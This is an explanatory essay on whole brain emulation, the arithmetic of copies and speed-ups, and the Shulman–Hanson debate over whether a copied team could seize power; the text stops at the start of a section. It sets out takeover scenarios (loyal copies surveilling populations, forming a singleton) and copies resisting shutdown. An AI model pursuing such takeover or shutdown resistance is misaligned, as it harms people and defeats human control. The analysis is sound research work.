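# Could fast or numerous copies of a mind seize power? Emulated minds, speed and the concentration of power

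## What emulated minds are, and what speed and copying mean

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind as software. Engineers would scan a particular person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model, which would think and act much as that person did. Nobody is close to doing this for a human, but people have argued about the consequences since at least the 1990s. Unlike a person's mind, an emulated mind would be software that its owner could copy like any other file and run faster on a faster computer.

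Suppose one competent person could become a million people, or could think a thousand times faster than everyone else. Some writers believe a small team of such minds could take decisive economic or political power. Others believe competition would prevent it, or point out that very clever people have never taken over the world. To judge between these views, it helps to know what an emulation would be, and how many the world's computers could run and at what speed.

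### Scan, model, run

The standard account of how to emulate a brain comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written after a workshop in Oxford. It divides the work into three steps.

The scan would probably destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice under a microscope. Most of the workshop's participants thought the images would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less.

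Software then turns the images into a model. It lines up the slices, traces each neuron through the stack, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next) and uses each part's appearance to estimate how it behaves. The resulting model is a database of parts, with rules for how each part changes in response to its neighbours.

A computer runs the model by applying those rules repeatedly, moving it forward a fraction of a millisecond each time. The emulation also needs a body and surroundings, real or virtual, because people cut off from sensation and movement start to lose mental abilities within days. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that even a convincing virtual world would take only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to emulate the brain.

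Emulating a brain does not require a theory of intelligence. Engineers have to know how a neuron responds to its inputs, but not why a patch of cortex is wired as it is or how the whole brain produces a plan or a joke. Sandberg and Bostrom add that engineers do need some understanding of function to know which data matter and to test whether the model works. Emulation also assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail the brain's finer workings do not affect behaviour, much as a programmer can ignore the individual electrons in a chip. If the brain has no such level, emulation is probably infeasible.

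An emulation has to meet a stricter standard than a simulation. If x(t) is the state of a brain at time t and I is its inputs, the brain follows some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A simulation only has to give the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. An emulation also has to follow the same rule f, though its states may be labelled differently. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

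Even a very good emulation would not predict exactly what the original person would have done next. A circuit of just three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that an emulation's behaviour stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. For the same reason, two runs of the same emulation will come to behave differently over time.

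They also distinguish three kinds of high-level success: an emulation that can fill a social role such as a job, one that is conscious, and one that is the same person as the original. The first is what matters for a question about power, because a team of emulations that can do everything its human originals could do is just as dangerous or harmless whether or not it is conscious.

### Copies, speed-ups and saved states

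An emulation's speed-up is the number of hours of thinking it does in one ordinary hour. At a speed-up of 1,000, it does an eight-hour day's thinking in 29 seconds and a year's in a little under nine hours. The speed-up can also be below one, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought early emulations might well run slower than people if computing power was scarce.

A copy of an emulated mind is a second running instance that starts with the same memories and aims and then has its own experiences. After a week of separate work, two copies know different things and have to tell each other what they have learned, as colleagues do.

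A saved state is a stored snapshot of an emulation from which its owner can start fresh copies. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013), a short blog post, makes a good case that saved states can do more than serve as backups, which is how people usually think of them. If the owner saves a person at their intellectual best, the same fresh, well-rested mind can spend an hour on each of a hundred problems. The owner can start some copies with a firm assurance that a disputed claim is true and others with an assurance that it is false, so that no single mind has to hold both possibilities open. The owner can also run a controlled experiment in which the treatment group and the control group are the same person. These uses get much more out of the person than an ordinary working life does, though they don't make the person any cleverer.

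A decisive lead is an advantage large enough for one group to impose its will on all others. A singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a single decision-making body with no rival able to challenge it. Neither guarantees the other. A group might hold a decisive lead and decline to use it, and a world government founded by treaty would be a singleton formed without conquest.

### Faster, more numerous, cleverer

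Discussions of emulation often confuse being faster, more numerous and cleverer, and this confusion causes a fair amount of the disagreement.

Speed reduces the time needed for thinking in which every step depends on the one before. A physicist at a thousandfold speed-up could work through ten years of theory in under four days, provided the work needed nothing from outside. Extra copies help with tasks that can be divided, such as checking ten thousand lines of inquiry, staffing an office in every city or reading every document in an archive. A million copies will not finish a single long proof a million times sooner, because most of them would be waiting for others to prove earlier steps. Being cleverer means having ideas that the original person would never have reached, however long they had, or reaching ideas by a route the original could not follow.

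At first, emulations would have the advantages of speed and numbers, but each would be only as intelligent as the person scanned. Engineers would have copied the brain without needing to understand it, so they wouldn't know how to improve it. Improvements might come later, perhaps from the emulations' own research, but that claim needs a separate argument.

It is also unclear how much speed alone would help. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* says that thinking speed does not seem to be a major limit on having good ideas, and treats the reuse of saved states as the bigger change. Anyone who expects a fast or numerous team to beat the rest of the world has to explain how speed and numbers could achieve what people normally credit to genius.

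### The exchange rate between copies and speed

An owner with a fixed stock of computers has to choose between more copies and faster ones. If the stock performs H operations per second, and one emulation at human speed needs c operations per second, then

(number of copies) × (speed-up) = H ÷ c.

Hardware that runs a million copies at human speed could instead run a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed or, in theory, one copy at a million times human speed. More copies and faster copies are therefore largely alternative uses of the same computing power. Anyone who assumes both a million copies and a thousandfold speed-up must also assume enough hardware to run all the copies at that speed.

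The exchange only works as far as hardware can run a single mind that fast. A brain spread over many chips is limited by the time signals take to travel between them. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that because the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, the shortest delay across the brain is about one millisecond. Light covers 300 kilometres in that time, so an emulation running at human speed can spread over computers up to 300 kilometres apart without longer delays than the brain already has. By the same reasoning, the maximum distance falls to 300 metres at a thousandfold speed-up, roughly the size of a large data centre, and to 30 centimetres at a millionfold.

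Real machines would reach their limits sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues note that brain models typically update every neuron and synapse each 0.1 milliseconds. At a thousandfold speed-up, the system would have to finish each round of calculation and messaging in 100 nanoseconds. They also show that peak processing power has roughly tripled every two years, while over the same interval memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Buying more chips adds copies fairly reliably, but it adds speed only up to a point, and nobody yet knows where that point lies for a human-scale model.

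An owner with slow connections would prefer many minds at ordinary speed, but one short of memory would prefer a few fast ones, because each copy needs its own working memory whatever its speed. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), on the website accompanying *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, put the figure at 1 to 3 petabytes for a human-scale model (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). A million copies at human speed would need a million times that. A thousand copies running a thousand times faster would do the same amount of thinking with a thousandth of that total.

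### How many minds the world's computers could run

*What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016), from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates how many human-like minds the world's computers could have run. It puts the world's computing hardware at 200 exaFLOPS or more, where one exaFLOPS is 10^18 arithmetic operations per second. Published estimates for the brain ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, with a median of 10^18. At the median, all the world's computers could have run roughly a hundred to a thousand minds. At the lowest estimate they could have run fewer than a hundred million, about one per cent of the human population, and at the highest they could not have run one.

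Grace concluded from the median that someone who seized every computer on Earth in 2016 would have gained about as many extra minds as a project could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year in wages. That is a lot of help, but not enough to outweigh everything else going on in the world.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite a single cluster of 100,000 chips, xAI's Colossus, with a theoretical peak of over 100 exaFLOPS, about half of Grace's figure for the entire world in 2016. A rough figure for the world in late 2026 is 10^22 operations per second, assuming a hundred clusters of that size, or ten million such chips. That assumption is probably low, but the result falls between Grace's two growth rates, which give about 2 × 10^21 for 2026 (at 25 per cent a year) and 10^23 (at 86 per cent).

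Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10^19 operations per second, ten times Grace's median. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates rise with the amount of detail the model has to include, from 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons to 10^22 with the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts, and 10^25 with its chemistry as well.

| Operations per second for one mind at human speed | World in 2016 (2 × 10^20) | One large cluster (10^20) | Assumed world in 2026 (10^22) |
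|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 (lowest estimate in Grace) | 7 million | 3 million | 330 million |
| 10^18 (median in Grace) | 200 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10^19 (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 20 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10^22 (electrical detail, Sandberg and Bostrom) | one, 50 times slower than life | one, 100 times slower | 1 |
| 10^25 (chemical detail, Sandberg and Bostrom) | one, 50,000 times slower | one, 100,000 times slower | one, 1,000 times slower |

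On the middle estimates, all the hardware assumed for 2026 could run between one thousand and ten thousand emulated people at human speed, or between one and ten at a thousand times that speed. Running the million people in the opening question at human speed would take a hundred to a thousand times as much hardware. The world would have that much in 21 to 31 years at Grace's slower growth rate, or in 7 to 11 years at the faster one.

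These numbers are very unreliable and could be too high or too low. The models that Zanichelli and colleagues use for their hardware estimates leave out long-term changes in the synapses, so an emulation built that way could not form new memories, which would be a serious handicap in trying to seize power. Real computers also fall well short of their theoretical peaks. On the other hand, software that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, instead of at every time step, might reduce the computation needed by a couple of orders of magnitude. If the true requirement is near the lowest estimate, in the first row of the table, a fraction of one cluster could already run a million emulations. The alarming case therefore remains possible, but it requires either brains that take little computation to emulate or much more hardware.

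### Where emulation stands

No emulated mind exists. Zanichelli and colleagues, whose 2025 report is the most thorough recent survey, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. No laboratory has yet made a cell-by-cell recording of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The nearest attempts cover about 80 per cent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half of the 300 or so neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*.

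Among larger brains, the fruit fly's is the closest to being emulated. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the adult fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons, and in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned one of them into a running model. They gave every synapse the same basic strength and adjusted that one number until a known feeding circuit behaved correctly. When they compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, 91 per cent were correct. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it is good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information. The model is still some way from emulating a whole fly, because its neurons are silent until stimulated, it leaves out most of the chemistry that shifts a fly's moods and appetites, and it has no body. Other groups have built simulated fly bodies that walk and fly, but mostly with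 much simpler control systems.

The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped densely is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Projects now under way aim for ten cubic millimetres. Cost is a large part of the difficulty. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and that having people correct the computer's tracing errors would cost another $7–21 billion. Better automatic tracing is quickly bringing down the cost of correction.

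Human brain emulation is less advanced than it looks. Lu and colleagues have run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics chips. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. More importantly, it did not copy any particular person's brain, because the team set the connections statistically from medical scans, which cannot show individual neurons. The largest sample of human brain with visible synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and its first release included 104 neurons that people had checked by hand. At current speeds, imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away", which seems reasonable, though AI could speed up the tracing and modelling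 considerably.

The shortage is mostly of data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse-scale model needs only 5 to 10 petaFLOPS, which a small cluster can supply today, but nobody has the wiring data it would need. The necessary computers may therefore already exist when the first human emulation arrives, a situation known as a hardware overhang.

AI models already have the two properties that make emulation worrying, easy copying and speed. A company that has trained a model can start as many instances as its chips will run from one stored file, and a model can write a page of text in seconds. Engineers build these models by training on huge amounts of data, without scanning a brain, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains. The two fields still affect each other. Faster progress in AI prompted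 Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), where thirty researchers asked whether emulation could arrive early enough to matter. Calculations about copies and speed apply equally to AI models once the cost per mind is adjusted, but arguments that rely on an emulation having a particular person's loyalties, fears and ambitions apply less easily.

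## The case that a small copied team could take control

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether one project could improve its own technology so fast that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and many of the comments. In one post Hanson described emulation arriving as a business, in which competing firms would gradually cut costs and the leader would be unlikely to get far enough ahead to rule anyone. Carl Shulman, who also wrote about emulation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Hanson had overlooked that the leader would set its first cheap emulated engineers to work on making emulations cheaper.

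### From one engineer to millions

*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman, 2008) describes a billion-dollar project that might employ thousands of scientists and engineers of varying quality, who learn a lot while building a working prototype. At first, an emulation costs far more to run than a person costs to hire. The cost falls as the software improves, and eventually an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer earns.

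Once the project can emulate minds, it has little reason to hire. It can scan its best engineers, have an emulation study any missing subject at high speed, and then copy that emulation as many times as its computers allow. Experts are normally scarce because each one takes decades to educate, but the project needs to educate only one per subject. The supply of computers, rather than the supply of experts, then limits its research.

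Shulman expects a project with a government behind it to run "many millions" of copies at human speed straight away. This seems optimistic unless the cost of running a copy has already fallen well below an engineer's salary. At the break-even point, where a copy costs as much to run as an engineer earns, say $200,000 a year, five million copies would cost $1 trillion a year. But the argument doesn't depend on having millions at the start. A hundred thousand copies, at $20 billion a year, would already be a much larger workforce than the one that built the prototype, and every member would be as good as the project's best people.

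The next step is a feedback loop in which better emulation software lets the same computers run more researchers, who improve the software again. Hanson himself expected engineers to cut the computing each copy needs by several orders of magnitude fairly easily before progress got hard. A thousandfold cut would let the same chips run a hundred million copies instead of a hundred thousand. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make such cuts without understanding the brain well enough to improve the emulations' minds or to write an AI from scratch. If he is right, the project either makes much smaller cuts or soon has something cleverer than copies of its engineers.

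### A model of the feedback

Shulman describes the feedback with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulation. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing the project has, which Shulman treats as fixed in the short run. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s. Since h·e is the number of researchers at work, knowledge grows at the rate

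ds/dt = h·e(s).

Shulman gives no formula for e, and one early reader asked whether anybody could explain the passage "using equations". A simple choice is e(s) = a·s^β, where a is a constant and β measures how well research pays. Each doubling of knowledge multiplies efficiency by 2^β, so efficiency rises by 41 per cent if β is 0.5, doubles if β is 1, and nearly triples if β is 1.5. The proportional growth rate of knowledge is then

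(1/s)·ds/dt = a·h·s^(β−1).

If β is below 1, this rate falls as knowledge grows, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If β is 1, the rate is constant and knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If β is above 1, the rate rises with knowledge, each doubling takes less time than the last, and s becomes infinite at a finite date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something outside the model must slow growth before then.

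Suppose a project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough computers for 10,000 emulated researchers.

| β | Months for the first, second and third doubling | Knowledge after one year | Knowledge after one year with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 14, 20 | 2.3 times the start | 36 times the start |
| 1 | 8, 8, 8 | 2.7 times | 22,000 times |
| 1.5 | 7, 5, 3.5 | 4 times | infinite after 2.4 months |

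The last column bears on Shulman's claim that steady doubling requires a different function e(s) for each value of h, that improvement would slow to a crawl with much less hardware, and that with ten times more there would be "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". The model as it stands doesn't support this. If we measure time in units of hardware multiplied by years, τ = h·t, the equation becomes ds/dτ = e(s), which doesn't contain h. Ten times the hardware therefore takes the project through exactly the same history in a tenth of the time. This holds for any function e(s), not only powers of s. If growth slows with a small hardware base, it also slows with a large one, but sooner.

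Part of the claim holds on a more generous reading. A project that aims for knowledge to double every year, rather than just at some regular interval, needs a different e(s) for each h. Hardware can also create a real threshold if human researchers are still contributing. With H humans at work, knowledge grows at the rate ds/dt = H + h·e(s), and the feedback hardly matters until the emulations outnumber the humans, which happens sooner with more hardware.

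Speed alone may be enough to support Shulman's conclusion. Rivals, governments and armies would still move at the ordinary pace, so a project that makes ten years of progress in one gains nine years on them, even if its growth is slowing throughout. If the project starts with the same 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge but a million copies, then at β = 0.5 efficiency rises 51-fold in the first year, and the million copies become 51 million. At β = 0.2, where research yields very little, efficiency still triples. These figures are on the high side, because they count each copy as a full extra researcher when many would duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. They also assume a million copies at the start. On the middle estimates, all the computers assumed for 2026 could run at most about 10,000 copies, and with that many, efficiency rises by only half in the first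 year at β = 0.5.

The hardware may not stay fixed either. In a 2012 discussion of the post, *[SEQ RERUN] Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, one reader objected that a project could rent as much computing as it could afford, by the hour, from a cloud provider. Another replied that cutting-edge computing often needs custom machines. If the objector is right, and better emulations earn money to rent more computers, then h grows along with s and the feedback is stronger than β alone implies.

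### What is known about β

Nobody can measure β for emulation because no emulations exist. The nearest evidence comes from AI research, where economists now use models of the same form. *Takeoff speeds report*, an analysis of how quickly AI might advance, credits Shulman especially with introducing many of its core ideas. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) models research input under full automation as a fixed stock of computing multiplied by software efficiency, which is Shulman's h·e.

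These models usually call the exponent r. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, which would mean runaway growth, but the ranges are wide and two of the three reach well below 1. They also warn that the estimates come from years when computing was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more hardware. The estimates would then be too high for a project with a fixed stock of computers, the case Shulman describes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the efficiency exponent at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The evidence so far does not show whether growth would slow down or run away.

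Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold up everything else. With both conditions, 49 per cent of the simulations produced runaway growth. An emulation would meet the second condition more easily than an AI model, because from its first day a faithful copy of an engineer could do any desk work the engineer could.

Testing is a bigger difficulty for emulation. Engineers who simplify an emulated brain must run it long enough to see whether it stays sane, and that takes computers away from the researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research that needs both labour and computing for experiments. If extra labour can readily replace experiments, software alone could still produce an intelligence explosion. If it can't, an explosion requires conditions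 so favourable that a constant human staff would also produce one. In that case, millions of extra researchers could spend most of their time waiting for computers.

Even if β is above 1, the infinite growth in the equation depends on improvements taking effect as soon as somebody thinks of them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. Writing, testing and installing new emulation software would take some minimum time, so one should read the bottom row of the table as very fast growth at most.

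### How a project could get the computers

The simplest route is for a government to give the project a large share of the country's data centres. Shulman thinks it absurd to suppose that a private firm would be left alone to try, but he describes how one might manage it. The firm could sell what its emulations make, such as music, games and books, through an ordinary-looking company, without revealing who made them. It would keep the emulations on its own machines, where thieves would struggle to copy them. Or it could approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control large data centres, prove that it had emulations by producing complex original work faster than any human could, and win them over by promises, persuasion or threats.

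Selling would be slow, because a firm that cleared a billion dollars a year could pay for only 5,000 copies at the break-even cost assumed earlier, about the size of the staff it started with. A few rich backers could provide much more money, but each extra person who knows the secret might reveal it.

Hanson thought the firm would find the revenue from selling emulations irresistible. Shulman replies in the comments that a firm which alone knows how to make a cheap emulation gets a far higher return on research than anybody else. Once it sells emulations, the design will probably leak and rivals will compete away the profits, so even a firm interested only in money would benefit from keeping the design secret for a while and improving it. Shulman also mentions that the firm could borrow, and notes that if it succeeded completely, no court could force it to repay, so its creditors would have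 to trust it.

### The national project

Shulman describes the fullest scenario in his comments on Hanson's post. A leading nation that hosts a large fraction of the world's computers develops emulation in a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Knowing what copies could do, it scans only people chosen for intelligence, expertise and loyalty. It then tests the emulations' loyalty far more thoroughly than anyone could test a person's, because it can examine their digital brains directly and run experiments that destroy copies. It regularly replaces running copies with fresh ones from saved states, and earlier versions check whether learning or modification has changed the later ones' values.

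The state fills its data centres with these minds. Some take over military robots and automated vehicles, and others watch the population, until no rebellion could succeed. A foreign attack would mean nuclear war, as it would today. Meanwhile, other copies, running a thousand or a million times faster than people, work to make emulation more efficient. After what Shulman calls billions of person-years of labour, they build new infrastructure within days and extend their control to the rest of the planet. The result is a singleton with the values of the original project.

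If all the computers assumed for 2026 could run 10,000 emulations, one billion person-years of work would take them 100,000 years. The lowest published estimate of the computing power a brain needs would allow 330 million emulations, which would take three years. To finish in a week, the state would need more than fifty billion emulations running at human speed, or proportionally fewer faster ones. The scenario therefore depends on the feedback having already multiplied efficiency many times, or on far more computers than exist now.

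The state also begins with territory, an army and nuclear weapons, so the copies add to power that is already large. This makes the domestic half of the scenario quite believable. Soldiers and police who refuse to obey have often limited what rulers can do, and loyal copies would remove that limit. The foreign half is less convincing, because if nuclear weapons deter other countries from attacking the project, they should also deter the project from attacking nuclear-armed countries, unless its new technology can disable their weapons before they use them. Shulman doesn't explain how it would do that.

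Shulman also sketches a private version, in which the first successful firm scans a few capable people who share an ideology. The firm replaces thousands of hired experts with millions of copies that start with the same aims. The copies buy computers in several countries, lobby and bargain with governments, and hire or build whatever they need to act in the physical world. Ordinary cartels tend to break up because members pursue their own interests, and Shulman thinks copying would solve that problem on an unprecedented scale.

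### Why governments would step in

Shulman thinks a state is more likely than a firm to take control this way, because governments would nationalise any firm that got close. Large numbers of cheap emulations would push most people's wages below what they need to live on and upset the military balance between countries. Democracies would have to choose between denying the vote to a new majority of emulations and handing power to it. Shulman doubts that any American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology in private hands, and thinks governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson answered that emulation was no more warlike than other technologies that undercut competitors on cost.

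*Billion Dollar Bots*, a guest post by the economist James Miller, describes how governments might come to understand the importance of emulation in time to act. Miller expects fame to tempt some group into building an emulation long before it makes commercial sense. With $300 million, the group could rent about $3 billion worth of off-peak hardware for a thousand hours, enough to show that emulation works. This first emulation might take ten seconds to do one second's thinking and would be useless as a worker. But because computers were getting cheaper, everyone would expect emulations to transform the economy within their lifetimes. Governments would then spend trillions on national projects. Miller compares the United States and China to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer that they go slowly and carefully, but each does better by rushing, whatever the other does.

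Miller's warning period would give presidents time to see the danger and take control, which supports one part of Shulman's case, but it would also give rival states time to start their own projects, which weakens another part. The warning also depends on the early emulations being public. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies use new systems internally first, and that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. An emulation project that kept its prototype secret might likewise be well advanced before any government understood what it had.

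### Wages and restraint

Hanson argued that even if one group gained a decisive lead, self-interest would restrain it, as it has usually restrained the rich and powerful. A ruler who wipes out a productive population loses its trade and taxes.

Shulman replies that this restraint disappears once human labour is worth too little. Competition among copies would push pay for most work down towards subsistence, which for an emulation is the cost of the computers it runs on. As computing got cheaper, pay would fall below the cost of feeding and housing a person. Most humans would then produce less than they consume. A ruling group with no sympathy for them would gain nothing from their work or taxes, and could find other uses for their land and resources. Miller gives the example of ten people on an island with limited food, where any one of them might live longest by killing the rest.

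The argument removes one reason for restraint, but Shulman says that altruistic reasons would remain. Shulman expects most groups with a decisive lead to start by disarming everyone else, killing only where they thought it necessary to stop others from developing the same technology. The greater worry is that even a group with good intentions might later drift towards keeping the world's resources for itself. Shulman would rather avoid the race through treaties backed by inspection than trust the motives of whoever was winning.

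### What the case depends on

The project needs a great deal of hardware soon after emulation becomes cheap, and a hardware overhang would supply it. Without an overhang, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, as Miller imagined, and the world will have years to react.

The team also needs a lasting lead, which depends heavily on β. Suppose two projects each start with 10,000 researchers and 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge, but one starts a year after the other. If β is 0.5, the leader has 2.3 times as much knowledge as the follower when the follower starts, but only 1.2 times as much nine years later. If β is 1, the ratio stays at 2.7. The ratio keeps growing only if β is above 1, and then a year's head start can become overwhelming. If β is below 1, the leader has to turn its advantage into power early or lose most of it.

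The copies also have to stay united. Shulman thinks that shared values, frequent resets to saved states and the knowledge that disunity would be disastrous could keep them together for long enough. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* also argues that competition would favour groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves.

In another post in the debate, Shulman draws on Hanson's own competitive economy, in which better-trained emulations constantly replace older ones that can no longer pay for their computers. He imagines millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, who learn that a new programming language has made them obsolete and that their host is about to shut them all down. Shulman argues that human owners will probably lose their wealth if the Alices resist, and that owners who can make them submit can also make copies obedient enough to build a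 singleton. This is a good argument against assuming that copies will be docile at work and unreliable in a conspiracy. But it is less conclusive than it looks, because police and courts might manage to evict one group of copies at a time even if nobody could hold millions of them to a secret plan.

Finally, a copied team would have to turn its thinking into control over people and things. Shulman suggests that emulations might design automated factories that could double their own number in less than a week, which would quickly give them a physical economy to match their intellectual one. Chan and colleagues take the danger of lost checks on power seriously, but they allow that even AI systems far more capable than humans might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains for specialised materials take time. Even with excellent designs for self-replicating factories,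 a project would have to build the first one at the speed of ordinary construction.

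## The case that competition would prevent any takeover

Robin Hanson agrees with Shulman that emulations would transform the economy within a few years, but he doesn't think any one team would end up ruling it. He has made nearly the same core argument in a 1994 magazine article, the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky and a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). He argues that emulations are a cheaper kind of labour, and that firms would compete over them as they compete over anything else that cuts costs.

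### A race with many runners

Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) begins by describing how investors might fund the first emulation. A project with a one per cent chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but nobody who controls that much money would believe the engineers. Once an attempt costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most run out of money within a decade, and the others learn from their failures. Eventually one group produces an emulation that is sane and cooperative.

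Hanson thinks the nearest rival would then be hardly more than a year behind, because he can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain. With only a few ways, some rivals would already be using a method close to the winner's, so they wouldn't have to retool before copying it, as they would if there were many. News of the success would also bring them a lot of money.

The first emulation is too expensive to sell, so the leader's engineers look for ways to cut the computing it needs. A few insights save a lot of computing, but Hanson expects most of the gain to come from thousands of small improvements, which depend as much on good management and good suppliers as on brilliance. Selling is also slow, because regulators may take months or years to approve emulated workers, and customers need time to accept them and reorganise around them. Different firms may therefore be the first to make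 an emulation, the first to sell one and the first to make them really cheap.

Information also leaks to competitors. Hanson thinks humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees had no way to copy human innovations, whereas the first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Shulman replied that organisations often keep technical secrets for months, and armies for years, when the staff believe in the cause. Manhattan Project secrets reached the Soviet Union because many of the project's scientists sympathised with communism, and counterintelligence against Germany worked better. This is a good, if limited, reply, because a leader that is a year ahead needs to keep its secrets for only about a year.

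Hanson concludes that the leader might earn many trillions of dollars, and that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as industrial Britain once did. He doesn't see how anyone could gain more power than that without a strong world government or a powerful cartel. That would still be considerable power. At its height Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's people, most of whom had no say in it, but its rivals were still able to build their own factories and fleets.

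Hanson also suspects that people who imagine a small group outgrowing the world picture something like a self-sufficient tribe, whereas modern firms depend on suppliers and on advances made elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepted this for present-day technology. He guessed that someone in 1950 who received a modern computer couldn't use it to take over the world, because computing relies on a supply chain of chip factories. He thought this limit wouldn't apply to a factory that could copy itself, with an emulation inside to do the research. Until somebody builds such a factory, the leading emulation project will have to buy its chips from the same suppliers as everyone else.

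### Does a lead feed itself?

In Shulman's scenario, the leader extends its lead by having its emulations work on making emulations cheaper. Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". His objection rests on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative you give up. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50,000 a year to run and would rent for $200,000. If the leader keeps the engineer for its own research, it gives up $200,000 in rent. A rival that rents the same engineer also pays $200,000, so the research costs both firms the same.

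Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its engineers at wholesale prices while everyone else pays retail, and that this advantage compounds. Hanson replied that if buying from yourself saved so much money, firms would merge into giant conglomerates, but conglomerates usually do worse than their parts would as separate firms.

In this exchange Hanson is right about a firm that sells its emulations and mostly wrong about one that keeps them secret. If nobody else can rent an emulated engineer, rivals have to hire human ones at $200,000, and the leader gets four times as much research for each dollar. Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it wanted, but this would help less than it might seem to, because the rival would also be short of engineers. Hanson's case therefore depends heavily on his prediction that the leader would find the revenue from selling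 too tempting to pass up.

### How pay falls to the price of a computer

Once several firms sell emulations, wages fall. Hanson explained why in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), using the example of a contract lawyer. The numbers here are invented for illustration. A country has 1,000 contract lawyers who each earn $200,000 a year. Clients spend a total of $200 million a year on contracts, however many lawyers there are. One lawyer becomes an emulation, and the computers to run each copy of her cost $10,000 a year.

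| Lawyers at work | Yearly pay of each | What a copy has left after paying for its computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200,000 | $190,000 |
| 2,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 5,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 20,000 | $10,000 | nothing |

The first copy can easily repay a loan for her computers, so an investor will fund her. The same is true of later copies, but each one lowers every lawyer's pay slightly, and investors stop only when pay has fallen to $10,000. By then there are twenty times as many lawyers, and most of the human ones have left because they can't live on the pay. If computers halve in price, the copying starts again and continues until 40,000 lawyers earn $5,000 each. If clients wanted less extra legal work than this, there would be fewer copies, but pay would fall to the same level.

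Most lawyers might refuse to copy themselves or to work for so little. That makes no difference as long as a few capable ones accept, enough that they can't collude to keep pay high. Investors would look for such people. Hanson expects those who accept to multiply until their attitudes become normal, including a willingness to see deleting a recent copy as no worse than forgetting a party.

Bill Woolsey, commenting on the economics site Econlib (2016), asked why anyone would want so many copies. Human populations grew until people were poor because people like sex and children, but nobody makes an emulation by accident. In the lawyer example, though, each investor wants the profit from one more lawyer, even if nobody wants 20,000 of them. Elsewhere on the site, Hanson told Woolsey that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its workers need to subsist, which for emulations means computers,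 energy and cooling. For most of history farmers likewise mostly grew food to feed farmers, so such an economy can exist even though it sounds circular.

### Who gets the money

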